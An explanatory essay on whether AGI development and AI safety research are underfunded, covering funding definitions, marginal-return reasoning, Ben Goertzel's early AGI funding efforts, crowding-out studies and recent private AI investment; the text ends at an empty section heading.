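# Do AGI Development and AI Safety Research Deserve Public Promotion and Funding?

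## What does it mean to say that AGI development or AI safety research is underfunded?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. AGI development is the research, engineering and computing used to make AI systems more general and more capable. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It includes work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend), interpretability (finding out how a model turns its inputs into outputs) and tests of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. People have said that each field gets too little money and public support. Judging such a claim requires asking separately how much the field matters, whether it gets too little, and whether one more dollar or campaign would change anything.

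People disagree about both definitions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, uses "AGI" for AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects such definitions, also cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that ties AGI to at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores a system on ten mental abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%, with zero for both on storing new long-term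 memories. The choice of definition matters less for funding questions than one might expect, because a company that trains a larger model for its customers is usually building a more general one too.

The definition of safety research makes more difference. Song and colleagues consider only technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and leave out policy research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favor a much broader definition, which covers every project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, including work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy. They argue that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice reserve the label for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. Most of the dispute about funding concerns the narrower field.

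### Who pays

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do most AGI development and pay for it with investors' capital and their own revenue. Microsoft, for instance, agreed in 2023 to put $10 billion into OpenAI. Governments support some of the underlying science through grants to universities.

Safety research has more varied funders. The same companies employ their own safety teams. Outside the companies, foundations are major funders, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) identifies Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the largest. Its money comes mainly from the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The OpenAI Foundation, a newer funder, is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends partly on the commercial success of AGI development. Governments, companies and charities also pool money. The UK AI Security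 Institute's Alignment Project is a fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the charity Schmidt Sciences. The AI Safety Fund drew on money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

### Work that belongs to both fields

Some work is both AGI development and safety research. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers that people prefer. This makes the model more helpful and less likely to insult users. Companies often hesitate to adopt safety measures that carry an "alignment tax" (extra cost or lost performance), but *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) does not count this reluctance among the ways RLHF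 could fail, because companies want the technique for commercial reasons anyway.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure the overlap between safety and capabilities. They reduced the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests to one capability score per model, using the first principal component, which is the direction along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely the models' rankings on various safety tests matched their ranking on that score. MT-Bench, a common "alignment" test of how well a model's answers suit human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability. Two ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5% with each other, so by this measure MT-Bench is another capability test. The models are old by now, and the study compared tests, so it doesn't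 establish how much the underlying research overlaps. It does show how a company could train a bigger model and report the result as progress on safety.

Safety research can also advance AI capabilities. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked about research priorities in AI reliability and security, worried that research on forecasting AI capabilities would enable advances with harmful uses, which could cancel the safety benefit. Any total for "safety spending" therefore depends on how much of the shared work it counts. The field looks well funded if the total includes all of RLHF, but poorly funded if RLHF is left out.

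### Four claims behind one word

Someone who calls a field underfunded may be making any of these claims:

1. The absolute claim: the field gets little money.
2. The comparative claim: it gets little next to some other field. Song and colleagues come close to this when they ask for faster investment in safety research to keep pace with commercially driven growth in capabilities.
3. The proportional claim: it gets less than its importance warrants, for instance because its share of the money is far below its share of the harm at stake.
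4. The marginal claim: the next dollar would do more good here than elsewhere.

Only the marginal claim shows a donor or finance minister where to put the next dollar, and it can be false even when the others are all true. Two hypothetical fields, each meant to prevent a different kind of accident, can illustrate this.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses that still occur each year | $8 billion | $2 billion |
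| Present spending per year | $5 million | $500 million |
| Losses that present spending prevents per year | $200 million | $3 billion |
| Further losses that an extra $1 million would prevent | $0.8 million | $4 million |

Suppose field A accounts for 80% of the remaining losses but gets about 1% of the spending, a hundredth of what field B gets. Field A has only twenty trained researchers in the world, all of them already on a salary, so another million dollars would buy them equipment that they have little time to use. In field B, the same million would buy more of a safeguard that works, and each dollar would prevent five times as much loss. A donor who wants to prevent losses should therefore give to field B.

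A field suffers from underinvestment, in the economic sense, when one more dollar would bring more than a dollar's worth of benefit to society. Field A does not, because its next dollar would bring only 80 cents. Its average return is much higher, at $40 of prevented losses for every dollar spent so far, against $6 in field B. But the donor's decision depends on the marginal return, which is the benefit from the next dollar.

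The conclusion about field A applies only to this year and this use of the money. If the million went into training twenty more researchers, field A might overtake field B a few years later. The amount a field can spend well in a given period, which economists call its absorptive capacity, depends on people, organisations and ideas, all of which can grow. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says staff time is the main limit on the funder's own impact, and argues for giving early because organisations need time to hire and plan. The value of a dollar also depends on what it buys. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), extra computing power for safety helps relatively little when much safety progress happens without dedicated computing. Slowing AI research then helps more, because it gives that progress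 time to happen.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Philanthropists who try to estimate the marginal return for a whole field often use a framework with three factors. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at the organisation that is now Coefficient Giving, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. The quantitative version defines each factor as a ratio:

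- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, which is the quantity in the marginal claim. "% of the problem solved" cancels between importance and tractability, and "% increase in resources" cancels between tractability and neglectedness.

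The two invented fields show the arithmetic. In field A, solving 1% of the problem is worth $80 million. An extra $1 million raises spending by 20% and prevents 0.01% of the losses, so each 1% of extra resources solves 0.0005% of the problem. The extra $1 million is therefore worth $80 million × 0.0005 × 20, or $800,000, as in the table. In field B it is worth $20 million × 1 × 0.2, or $4 million. Field A is four times as important and a hundred times as neglected, which would put it ahead by a factor of 400, but field B is 2,000 times as tractable, so the extra $1 million is worth five times as much there.

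*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says neglectedness matters because returns diminish: people take the best opportunities first, so later money goes to worse ones. The charity thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources solves the same further amount of the problem. If the amount solved is k × ln(R), where R is the resources already in the field and k is a constant, then the next dollar adds about k/R. A field with $10 million therefore gets a hundred times as much from its next dollar as an equally important field with $1 billion and the same k. If returns are constant instead, the amount solved is k × R and the next dollar always adds k, so the size of a field's budget is no reason to prefer it.

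Neglectedness is thus a fallible reason to expect more from the next dollar. 80,000 Hours calls it a good proxy only where others neglect a problem for bad reasons. Its example is ageing, which underlies almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet only a tiny number of institutes study its causes. Many scientists believe the problem is very hard, which may be a good reason for so few institutes to work on it. *Against neglectedness*, an essay replying to the 80,000 Hours guide, argues that the guide still gives neglectedness too much weight.

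Estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness are meaningful together only if they refer to the same problem, and people disagree about what counts as AI safety. If someone measures importance by every harm that AI might do, but counts only grants for research on catastrophe as spending, the field will look more neglected than it is. Commercial work makes spending even harder to count. When 80,000 Hours assesses neglectedness, it usually counts only direct effort, the work of groups that consciously focus on a problem. It accounts for other work under tractability, since businesses doing related things will already have tried many of the promising approaches. By that method, a company's spending on RLHF to serve its customers would lower the tractability of safety research but not change its neglectedness. This is defensible, but 80,000 Hours finds tractability the hardest factor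 to estimate.

### What an extra dollar adds

Even a good estimate of the marginal return can mislead if someone else would have paid for the work. Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the funding or promotion. Crowding out happens when public or charitable money replaces private money that its owners would have spent anyway. Say a government gives a company $10 million for safety testing, and the company cuts its own testing budget by $6 million. Spending on testing rises by only $4 million, and the other $6 million in effect goes to the company's shareholders or its next model. Similarly, in AGI development, a grant for a model that investors were about to fund adds next to nothing, even if the model is important.

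Two other terms help explain why private funding might fall short. A spillover is a benefit or harm that falls on people other than those who pay for an activity. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. A published method for detecting a dangerous flaw in a model is close to a public good, since the developer's rivals can use it too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that exploratory safety research may be undersupplied because it has large upfront costs and benefits many who did not pay, which is the standard case for public research grants. AGI development has both kinds of spillover, since competitors pick up useful ideas and bystanders bear risks. The presence of spillovers therefore does not settle whether a field gets too little or too much funding.

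### Funding and promotion

Promotion is publicity, advocacy and political support that brings attention, people or money to a field. It often comes before funding, but either can occur without the other. A petition can gather a million signatures without changing any research budget. Funding can also come with little publicity. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than applications, and two donors supply most of the money it gives.

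80,000 Hours separates the two by scoring a field's spending, full-time staff and active supporters separately. On its scale, $10 million a year, 100 staff and 100,000 supporters each get the same score, and a field may well have plenty of one and little of another. Field A, with its twenty researchers, had no good use for another million this year. A campaign that persuaded ten capable people to retrain might have cost a tenth of that and done more, provided they would not have joined anyway.

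## Why did early AGI researchers say their field was underfunded, and what happened next?

In the 2000s and 2010s, most projects that openly aimed at AGI were small, and some of the people running them said that lack of money was holding them back. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who leads the open-source AGI project OpenCog, argued this for more than a decade. He and others claimed that AGI would bring enormous benefits and that a few million dollars a year would greatly speed up the work. They also said that universities and governments paid mainly for narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, such as chess, and that companies would not wait decades for a return. In the three-factor framework, the claim about benefits concerns importance, the claims about funders concern neglectedness, and the claim about speeding up the work concerns tractability.

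### The size of the prize

Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* reports that Goertzel told Forbes in a 2020 interview that people could solve any other problem, including death, mental illness and travel to the stars, by creating a benevolent AGI and asking it to find the solution. On that view, even a small chance of success would justify a lot of spending. If AGI were worth $1 trillion to the world, and a $25 million project raised the chance of getting it by one in 10,000, the expected benefit would be $100 million, four times the cost.

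This reasoning supports far too many projects. The potential benefit is the same for every AGI design, including designs that can't work, so its size doesn't help a donor choose among them. The one in 10,000 also has to be an addition to the chance that somebody else would build AGI anyway. If the project only brings AGI forward by a year, the donation adds just one year of AGI's benefits.

The benefits also depend on the AGI being "benevolent", and AGI researchers disagreed about how likely that was. For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for AGI specialists. They asked what would happen if an AI passed the Turing test by conversing well enough to be mistaken for a human. Four respondents thought a bad outcome for humanity was more than 60% likely, whether an open-source project, the US military or a private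 company built the system.

### Why universities and governments were wary

Ambitious AI research had lost public funding before. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science. He concluded that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and he especially criticised work on general-purpose robots. Methods that solved toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. British support for AI then shrank, and research continued at only a few universities. Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a large state programme of the 1980s, gave funders another reason for caution. Several AGI-09 respondents mentioned such projects as well-funded efforts that had followed a single approach and failed.

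However, funders may not have been the main reason for the turn to narrow AI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) attributes it to the technical difficulty of AGI, which led most researchers to work on something more practical. Many of those researchers then advised people with money. Goertzel complained in 2010 that a potential donor who asked the AI expert at a local university would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. A poll at a 2006 conference of AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, gives his complaint some support. In it, 41% of respondents said that it would take more than 50 years for computers to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen.

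Some public money did reach AGI projects, at least on a broad definition. Fitzgerald and colleagues, who count brain simulation as AGI research, list the European Commission's large-scale support for the Human Brain Project. US military research agencies also funded several university projects, mostly for basic science. But the survey contains little evidence that any government was trying to build AGI. So the premise that public funders neglected AGI was roughly right. It is harder to say whether they were wrong to neglect it, because the experts' pessimism may have been a good reason not to fund it, as may also be true of ageing research.

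### Why companies were expected to stay away

Goertzel knew from experience how unreliable private money could be. His company Webmind had a 45-person AGI research team between 1998 and 2001, and a small hedge fund was using its product for predicting financial markets. Then, by the company's own account, an overseas media firm pulled out of a multimillion-dollar investment while arranging to wire the money. Webmind could not quickly find another investor and announced that bankruptcy was extremely likely.

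Goertzel's next company, Novamente, paid for AGI research partly out of commercial work. By 2010 he estimated that his group had programmed about 40% of his design, CogPrime. The needs of Novamente's application projects had largely determined which parts were programmed, and he did not think those were the parts most useful for AGI.

Investors gave their own explanation in August 2018 at the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence in Prague. The Czech AI company GoodAI organised a panel there on investing in AGI, according to its *HLAI Conference*, which also gives the date. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest*, which covers the six-person panel, reports that venture capitalists wanted a profit in five to ten years and that AGI was too far away for that. Jakub Kotowski, who led AI work at a software subsidiary of the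 drug company MSD, thought the uncertainty would put off even firms the size of Google and IBM. Tak Lo, a partner at an Asian start-up investor, said he liked general AI "as an intellectual, but as an investor not as much".

The panelists concluded that governments should pay, since they have no shareholders waiting for a return. Once public money had produced a few workable solutions, private investors could take over the best of them. None of the panelists could say how a government should do this. Some suggested that it give the money to private managers such as themselves, and Futurism's reporter pointed out how much they stood to gain. The reporter went further than the panel, predicting that no technology company would achieve AGI until a government made it a priority.

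Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, a London company trying to build AGI, was already evidence against this, and DeepMind staff attended the Prague conference. The five-to-ten-year limit described venture capital reasonably well, but it applied less to a company with large profits from another business, which could wait longer.

### What a few million dollars was supposed to buy

In an interview with Sander Olson, published on the website Next Big Future on 8 June 2009, Goertzel called $3 million a year adequate. According to a summary that a reader posted at Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar travel, he saw an 80% chance of creating a sentient AI within ten years if he had that money. Without it, he still thought AGI 80% likely within twenty years. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that about $30 million would have brought AGI forward by a decade, though Goertzel expected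 somebody to build it anyway.

Goertzel worked out a fuller budget in 2010. It covered ten AI programmers, five programmers to make the software run efficiently across many machines, five people for robotics, five for a virtual world in which the AI could learn, and five for administration, testing and documentation. Goertzel, his long-time collaborator Cassio Pennachin and a business manager brought the team to 33. At $130,000 per person, the team would cost about $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to include computers and an office. Five years would cost $25 million in an ordinary US city, $35 million in Silicon Valley, and perhaps $10 million to $13 million in a cheaper country such as Brazil or China.

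This money was meant to produce an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character with roughly the understanding of a small child. It would respond sensibly if asked to build something surprising out of blocks. Researchers would then teach it and develop more advanced systems from it. Goertzel thought this might take three years or as many as eight. He admitted that his group still had to solve several research problems, each about the size of a PhD thesis, and that the whole design might be wrong. But he had been refining it since about 1996 and was confident in it.

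In 2010, OpenCog expected to have a handful of full-time staff for the next two years, and graduate students at Xiamen University in China were using its software in robots. Goertzel had also spoken to a number of people rich enough to pay for the full team. He said many were interested but not confident that the project would succeed. He hoped to persuade them with a demonstration that would do for AGI what the Sputnik satellite had done for space flight, but he needed money to build the demonstration.

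His colleagues gave this plan mixed support. Most respondents to the AGI-09 survey did not expect a big payoff if the field received $100 billion a year, and many thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable researchers. Several thought that so much money would slow the field down, for instance by turning scholars' attention to administration and making money. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) report in *How long until human-level AI?*, the journal version of the survey, that respondents were particularly sceptical about concentrating the money on a few approaches. Several preferred modest grants to many groups, which fits Goertzel's claim that a small sum could achieve a lot.

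The survey is weak evidence, though. It had only 21 respondents, and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about AGI. The respondents changed their forecasts by only a few years when they imagined the extra funding, but because of a typing error, some were asked to imagine $1 billion instead of $100 billion. Goertzel and colleagues argue that the doubts about massive funding were probably sincere, because the respondents would have been the first to benefit from it. That is reasonable, but researchers with unusual ideas might also prefer many small grants because a single large programme would probably back someone else's idea.

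### How many AGI projects there were

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, tried to list every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72, which looks like growth of 60%.

Most of the increase came from a wider search. For the 2020 survey, the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers. They added 39 projects to the list, but 24 of these had already been active in 2017. Including those 24 and one other project that had since stopped raised the 2017 total from 45 to 70. The first survey's methods would have found 13 of the 39 new entries. With the 33 original projects that were still active, that would have made 46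 in 2020, one more than the first survey counted in 2017.

| | 2017, original list | 2017, corrected list | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Based at least partly in private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Based at least partly in academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| About 15 full-time staff or fewer | 25 | 49 | 53 |
| About 50 full-time staff or more | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The corrected figures show a real shift from universities to private companies, but most of the projects were tiny, and some appeared to be one person's hobby. The 33-person team that Goertzel wanted in 2010 would have been larger than about 66 of the 72 projects active in 2020. The four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based brain simulation projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

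But the number of projects is a poor measure of funding, because a hobby and a laboratory with hundreds of staff each count as one. Fitzgerald and colleagues also left out groups that worked only on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many to examine individually, and they would have dominated the results. This made sense for the survey, but it excluded many of the people developing the methods that investors would soon fund.

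### What private investors paid for

In July 2019, eleven months after the Prague panel, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which openly aimed to build AGI. That was forty times Goertzel's budget for five years of work in the US. In 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion, four hundred times his budget, and private spending has grown much more since then.

Most of this money went into neural networks trained with ever more data and computing power, an approach few early AGI researchers had recommended. In the AGI-09 survey, a majority favoured "integrative" designs, which combine several techniques, as Goertzel's CogPrime did. In 2020 he still thought that Microsoft-backed OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were wasting their resources on "intellectual dead ends", and that progress with deep neural networks would stall fairly soon.

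The investors in Prague were wrong mainly in assuming that the returns from AGI research would come only at the end. They treated useful products and AGI as separate investments, but a language model turned out to be worth selling long before it could do most intellectual tasks, and a company could use the revenue, or the prospect of it, to pay for a more general model. Fitzgerald and colleagues called this possibility "AGI profit-R&D synergy", meaning that long-term AGI research also brings short-term profits. In 2020 they saw hints of it in the growing number of private projects, though they thought that general interest in AI might explain the growth equally well.

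Some early backers were not ordinary investors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and warnings about the dangers of AI helped some AGI companies to form. Public money also paid for some of the groundwork. In 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which receives government funding, started a programme on neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton, when the approach was unpopular. So the panelists were partly right that private investors would follow public funders, but Futurism's reporter was wrong that a government would first have to make AGI a priority.

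The AGI-09 respondents who doubted that massive funding would help also look mistaken, at least about neural networks. After about two years of very heavy spending, GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's score on the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues, though better methods explain part of that gain. It is unclear whether $100 billion would have achieved much with the computers of 2009. One respondent had argued that AGI would depend on tools that needed time to mature, however much anyone spent.

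### Whether the neglected designs deserved money

Private investment on this scale refutes the claim that companies would never pay for AGI development. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that companies won't pay for an approach until they can see a product in it. CogPrime and dozens of other designs stayed small while OpenAI grew. If one of those designs had a real chance of working, the market could have neglected it even as AGI development in general became well funded.

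Funding many of these projects would have been cheap by later standards. Giving 72 projects $5 million a year each would cost $360 million a year, or $1.8 billion over five years, which is less than a fifth of what Microsoft agreed to invest in OpenAI in 2023. Neural networks were also unfashionable, and they succeeded after patient funding. But people remember them because they succeeded, and many other unfashionable approaches failed. Some projects also could only have used a limited amount of money. Goertzel thought that at least half of his team would need previous experience with OpenCog or Novamente to avoid losing too much time learning the system, so he might have found few qualified people to hire with a second grant of the same size.

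The success of large neural networks weakens the case for other designs but does not rule them out. Deep learning kept improving for longer than Goertzel expected. A different design might still be better at storing long-term memories, which GPT-5 failed to do. A donor would want to see such a design do something useful that neural networks cannot, or do what they do at much lower cost.

Nobody knows whether Goertzel's $25 million would have been enough. The systems that investors did fund needed far more computing than that sum could have bought, but this shows only that their approach was expensive. Webmind offers more direct evidence, since its 45 researchers, a larger team than he later asked for, did not produce an AGI toddler in about three years. He could fairly answer that computers were much slower then and that the failure had taught him what to avoid.

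Goertzel's forecasts are difficult to use as evidence because they depended on money he said he didn't have. In 2009 he expected that reaching human-level AGI would take up to ten years with adequate funding. In 2020 he still named lack of funding as a main obstacle, and thought his group was fairly likely to reach human-level AGI in five to seven years with reasonable funding. A sceptic would say that the goal had barely come closer in eleven years, while Goertzel could reply that nobody had paid for the work.

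A donor could have tested the plan without paying for all of it. Goertzel had promised in 2010 that even if building the artificial toddler took seven or eight years, anyone would be able to see dramatic progress within three to five. Three years at $5 million a year would have cost $15 million, and the donor could have agreed with him in advance on what the system should be able to do by then.

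## Does AGI development need public money or promotion now?

Goertzel spent years looking for $25 million. Companies that want to build AGI now raise hundreds of times as much, and the technology companies that supply their computing spend even more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Much of that was for data centres and their chips.

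Those figures suggest an argument from additionality against promoting or subsidising AGI development, which is that more support changes little when work is already active and well financed. Investors no longer need to be persuaded that AGI is worth pursuing, and a company that receives a grant may do what it would have done anyway. The argument doesn't depend on whether faster AGI would be good, so both enthusiasts and people who fear AGI can accept it.

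### The arithmetic of a $1 billion grant

Let c be the share of a grant that crowds out other money. Then:

net effect = grant × (1 − c)

In the earlier example of a $10 million grant for safety testing, c was 0.6 and the net effect was $4 million. If c is 1, the grant adds nothing. A grant can also attract private money, which makes c negative and the net effect larger than the grant. Here is what could happen to a $1 billion grant for AGI development:

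| Other spending on the same work | c | Net effect | Net effect as a share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by $1 billion | 1 | $0 | 0% |
| Falls by $600 million | 0.6 | $400 million | 0.06% |
| Does not change | 0 | $1 billion | 0.14% |
| Rises by $500 million | −0.5 | $1.5 billion | 0.21% |

The four companies planned to spend $1 billion about every twelve hours. But this comparison makes the grant look too small, because much of that capital spending is not for research. Many of the data centres run existing models for customers, and Amazon's total also includes warehouses. Capital spending also excludes researchers' salaries, which makes the grant look larger by comparison. If a tenth of the $725 billion went into making AI more general and more capable, a $1 billion grant that displaced no private spending would add about 1.4% to that tenth.

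A small addition can still be worth making if its benefits exceed its cost. The companies' spending matters because it makes it more likely that someone would have funded the work anyway, and because returns probably diminish as spending grows. If returns diminish logarithmically, the next dollar in a field with $72.5 billion achieves about a seventieth of what it would in an otherwise similar field with $1 billion.

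Promotion should likewise get credit only for the people and money that would not have come anyway, and fewer people now need persuading that AGI might be possible than when Goertzel was looking for donors. Promotion could still matter where money isn't the obstacle. For example, a company that can easily afford a data centre may have to wait years to connect it to the electricity grid, and political support might shorten the wait.

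### What happens to private research when governments pay

*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviews 35 years of statistical studies of crowding out. It starts from a simple model in which a company ranks its possible research projects by expected return and works down the list until the next project would return less than it costs to raise the money.

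A grant can move the stopping point if it lets a company that is short of cash fund worthwhile projects further down the list, or if it pays for staff training or test equipment that raises the return on later projects. But if the grant pays for a project near the top, the company can withdraw its own money, and total research may hardly change. David and colleagues point out that officials have reasons to choose such projects, since agencies want successes to report and companies lobby for subsidies where they expect a profit.

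In 11 of the review's 33 sets of results, public money displaced private money on balance. Displacement was much more common in studies of individual firms or parts of firms (9 of 19) than in studies of whole industries or economies (2 of 14). Spillovers might explain some of this difference, because one firm's publicly funded discovery can lead its rivals to do more research, which a study of that firm alone would miss. Researchers' pay might also explain some of it, because if public money drives up their pay, total private spending can rise without more research being done. David and colleagues chose not to average the results because the subsidies, industries and countries differed too much for a single answer to be useful.

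Later research has leaned towards the view that subsidies stimulate private research. It has also dealt better with the problem that governments may fund industries that were about to grow anyway. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, got around this by using predicted changes in defence research budgets, which depend less on how promising an industry looks. They studied industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France. On average, a 10% increase in government-funded research brought a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm.

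An early version of the paper put the increase at 4.3%. ITIF (2019), a US technology policy think tank, calculated that even at that lower figure, about $70 billion of US defence research in 2004 led to roughly the same amount of additional private research. That makes c about −1, so each public dollar increased total research spending by about $2.

Applying these percentages to AGI development would be a mistake. If governments paid $5 billion a year for it and companies paid $72.5 billion, a 10% increase in public funding would cost $500 million, and a 5% increase in private funding would be worth about $3.6 billion, or more than $7 for each added public dollar. It's hard to believe that an extra $500 million from governments would lead companies to spend that much more. Defence research also differs from AGI development because the government is often the eventual customer. A defence research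 contract can be a sign that the government may later buy the product, whereas AI companies already have plenty of paying customers.

Even when a grant raises total spending, the money may go into higher pay. Goolsbee pointed out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that most research spending is salaries, and that the supply of scientists and engineers responds slowly to pay. Using US wage data, he found that federal research spending raised their wages significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well research subsidies work might be 30% to 50% too high. Firms that received no federal money also had to pay the higher wages, so they could afford less research.

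This could happen in AI. Suppose there are 1,000 qualified researchers, each paid $1 million a year, and nobody can train more this year. A government gives one laboratory $100 million to hire researchers, and the bidding raises everyone's pay by 10%. Total research spending rises by the full $100 million, so there is no crowding out in dollars, but the same 1,000 people are doing the research. The same could happen with advanced chips if their makers can't quickly produce more.

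According to the 2019 version of a paper by Moretti and colleagues, as quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, the extra private spending went partly into more research jobs, not just better pay. Higher pay may also persuade more people to train as researchers, though that takes years.

None of these studies covers AGI companies, so they can't provide a value for c. David and colleagues' model does suggest that a grant would most affect companies with good projects that they can't finance. Companies with capital budgets of more than $100 billion a year hardly fit that description. For work they already plan to do, c is probably close to 1.

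### Do unusual approaches still lack money?

The rise of OpenAI did not refute the narrower claim that investors may pay for neural networks but neglect designs such as CogPrime. A grant for a design that every company ignores would not displace private investment. In the past few years, investors have provided a kind of test of this claim by funding "neolabs", independent laboratories founded by prominent researchers who left large technology companies. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites figures from The Economist, which counted 29 neolabs founded over two years that had together raised $23 billion.

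Fewer than 35% of the 29 laboratories in The Economist's count had released anything commercial, so investors had backed at least 19 with nothing on sale. One of the best known, Safe Superintelligence, has reportedly raised $8 billion, including a later $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. Its website describes "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI that surpasses human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Another, Thinking Machines Lab, has raised $2 billion and launched a service for customising AI models. If the count includes both, the other 27 raised about $13 billion, an average of almost $500 million each. That is nearly twenty times what Goertzel wanted for five years' work.

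The venture capitalists at the 2018 Prague conference said AGI was too far from making a profit for people like them to fund it. Investors plainly no longer insist on seeing a product first, but it is much less clear that they now fund unusual ideas. Ilya Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence, had been OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mira Murati, who founded Thinking Machines Lab, had been its chief technology officer. Investors may have been backing the founders more than their approaches, and a new laboratory can train the same kind of neural network as an old one. The $23 billion is also no evidence about people whom every investor turned down, because a laboratory that never raised money would be unlikely to appear in the count.

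So a good design could still lack a famous founder and funding. A donor who thinks they have found one could ask which investors its developers approached and why those investors refused. It is a better sign if the investors didn't know the developers than if they had tried the approach and it failed. The sums would be small, since even $5 million a year for each of the 72 AGI projects active in 2020 would cost far less than the neolabs have raised. This supports modest grants to neglected designs, but not a general subsidy for AGI development.

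### Computing for universities and models that the public owns

Universities have a better claim to public money than companies. Researchers need many expensive chips to test an idea on a large model, and investors have little reason to pay for them if the researchers will publish the results for everyone to use. In the US, the National AI Research Resource is an attempt to provide shared computing and data. Public computing for universities probably displaces little private money, because most universities could not have bought it themselves.

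Public money for universities to rent chips doesn't necessarily increase the total amount of research. If chips are scarce, companies can't use the ones that universities rent. A government might welcome that exchange, since universities are more likely to publish what they learn. But much of the work would be in fields such as biology or the study of how existing models behave, so only part of the spending would support AGI development.

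Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, go further and propose "public AI", meaning models that anyone can use and that public bodies fund, provide and govern. A government could offer a public chatbot alongside the private ones, set up a national AI agency similar to a health service, or support library-like organisations that give people access to many models. Vincent and colleagues expect officials to learn about AI by building it, which would also help them regulate it. They also expect public AI to let outside researchers study the kind of inner workings that companies keep secret, and to give citizens a say in how a model behaves.

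This reason for public money does not depend on a shortage of private money. Private companies can spend $725 billion without producing any model that voters control. If the aim is public control, c should measure the share of publicly governed AI that would have existed without the project. That share may be close to zero even if the project adds nothing to total AI spending.

Vincent and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in the proposal: people won't use a public model unless it can compete with private ones. Private spending has grown enormously since they wrote in 2023, and so has the cost of keeping up. They suggest that even an unpopular public model might build government expertise and help set technical standards. They also allow for a much cheaper version, in which a public body runs a model developed by a company or an open-source project. This could give the public some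 control, but it would do little to bring AGI closer.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

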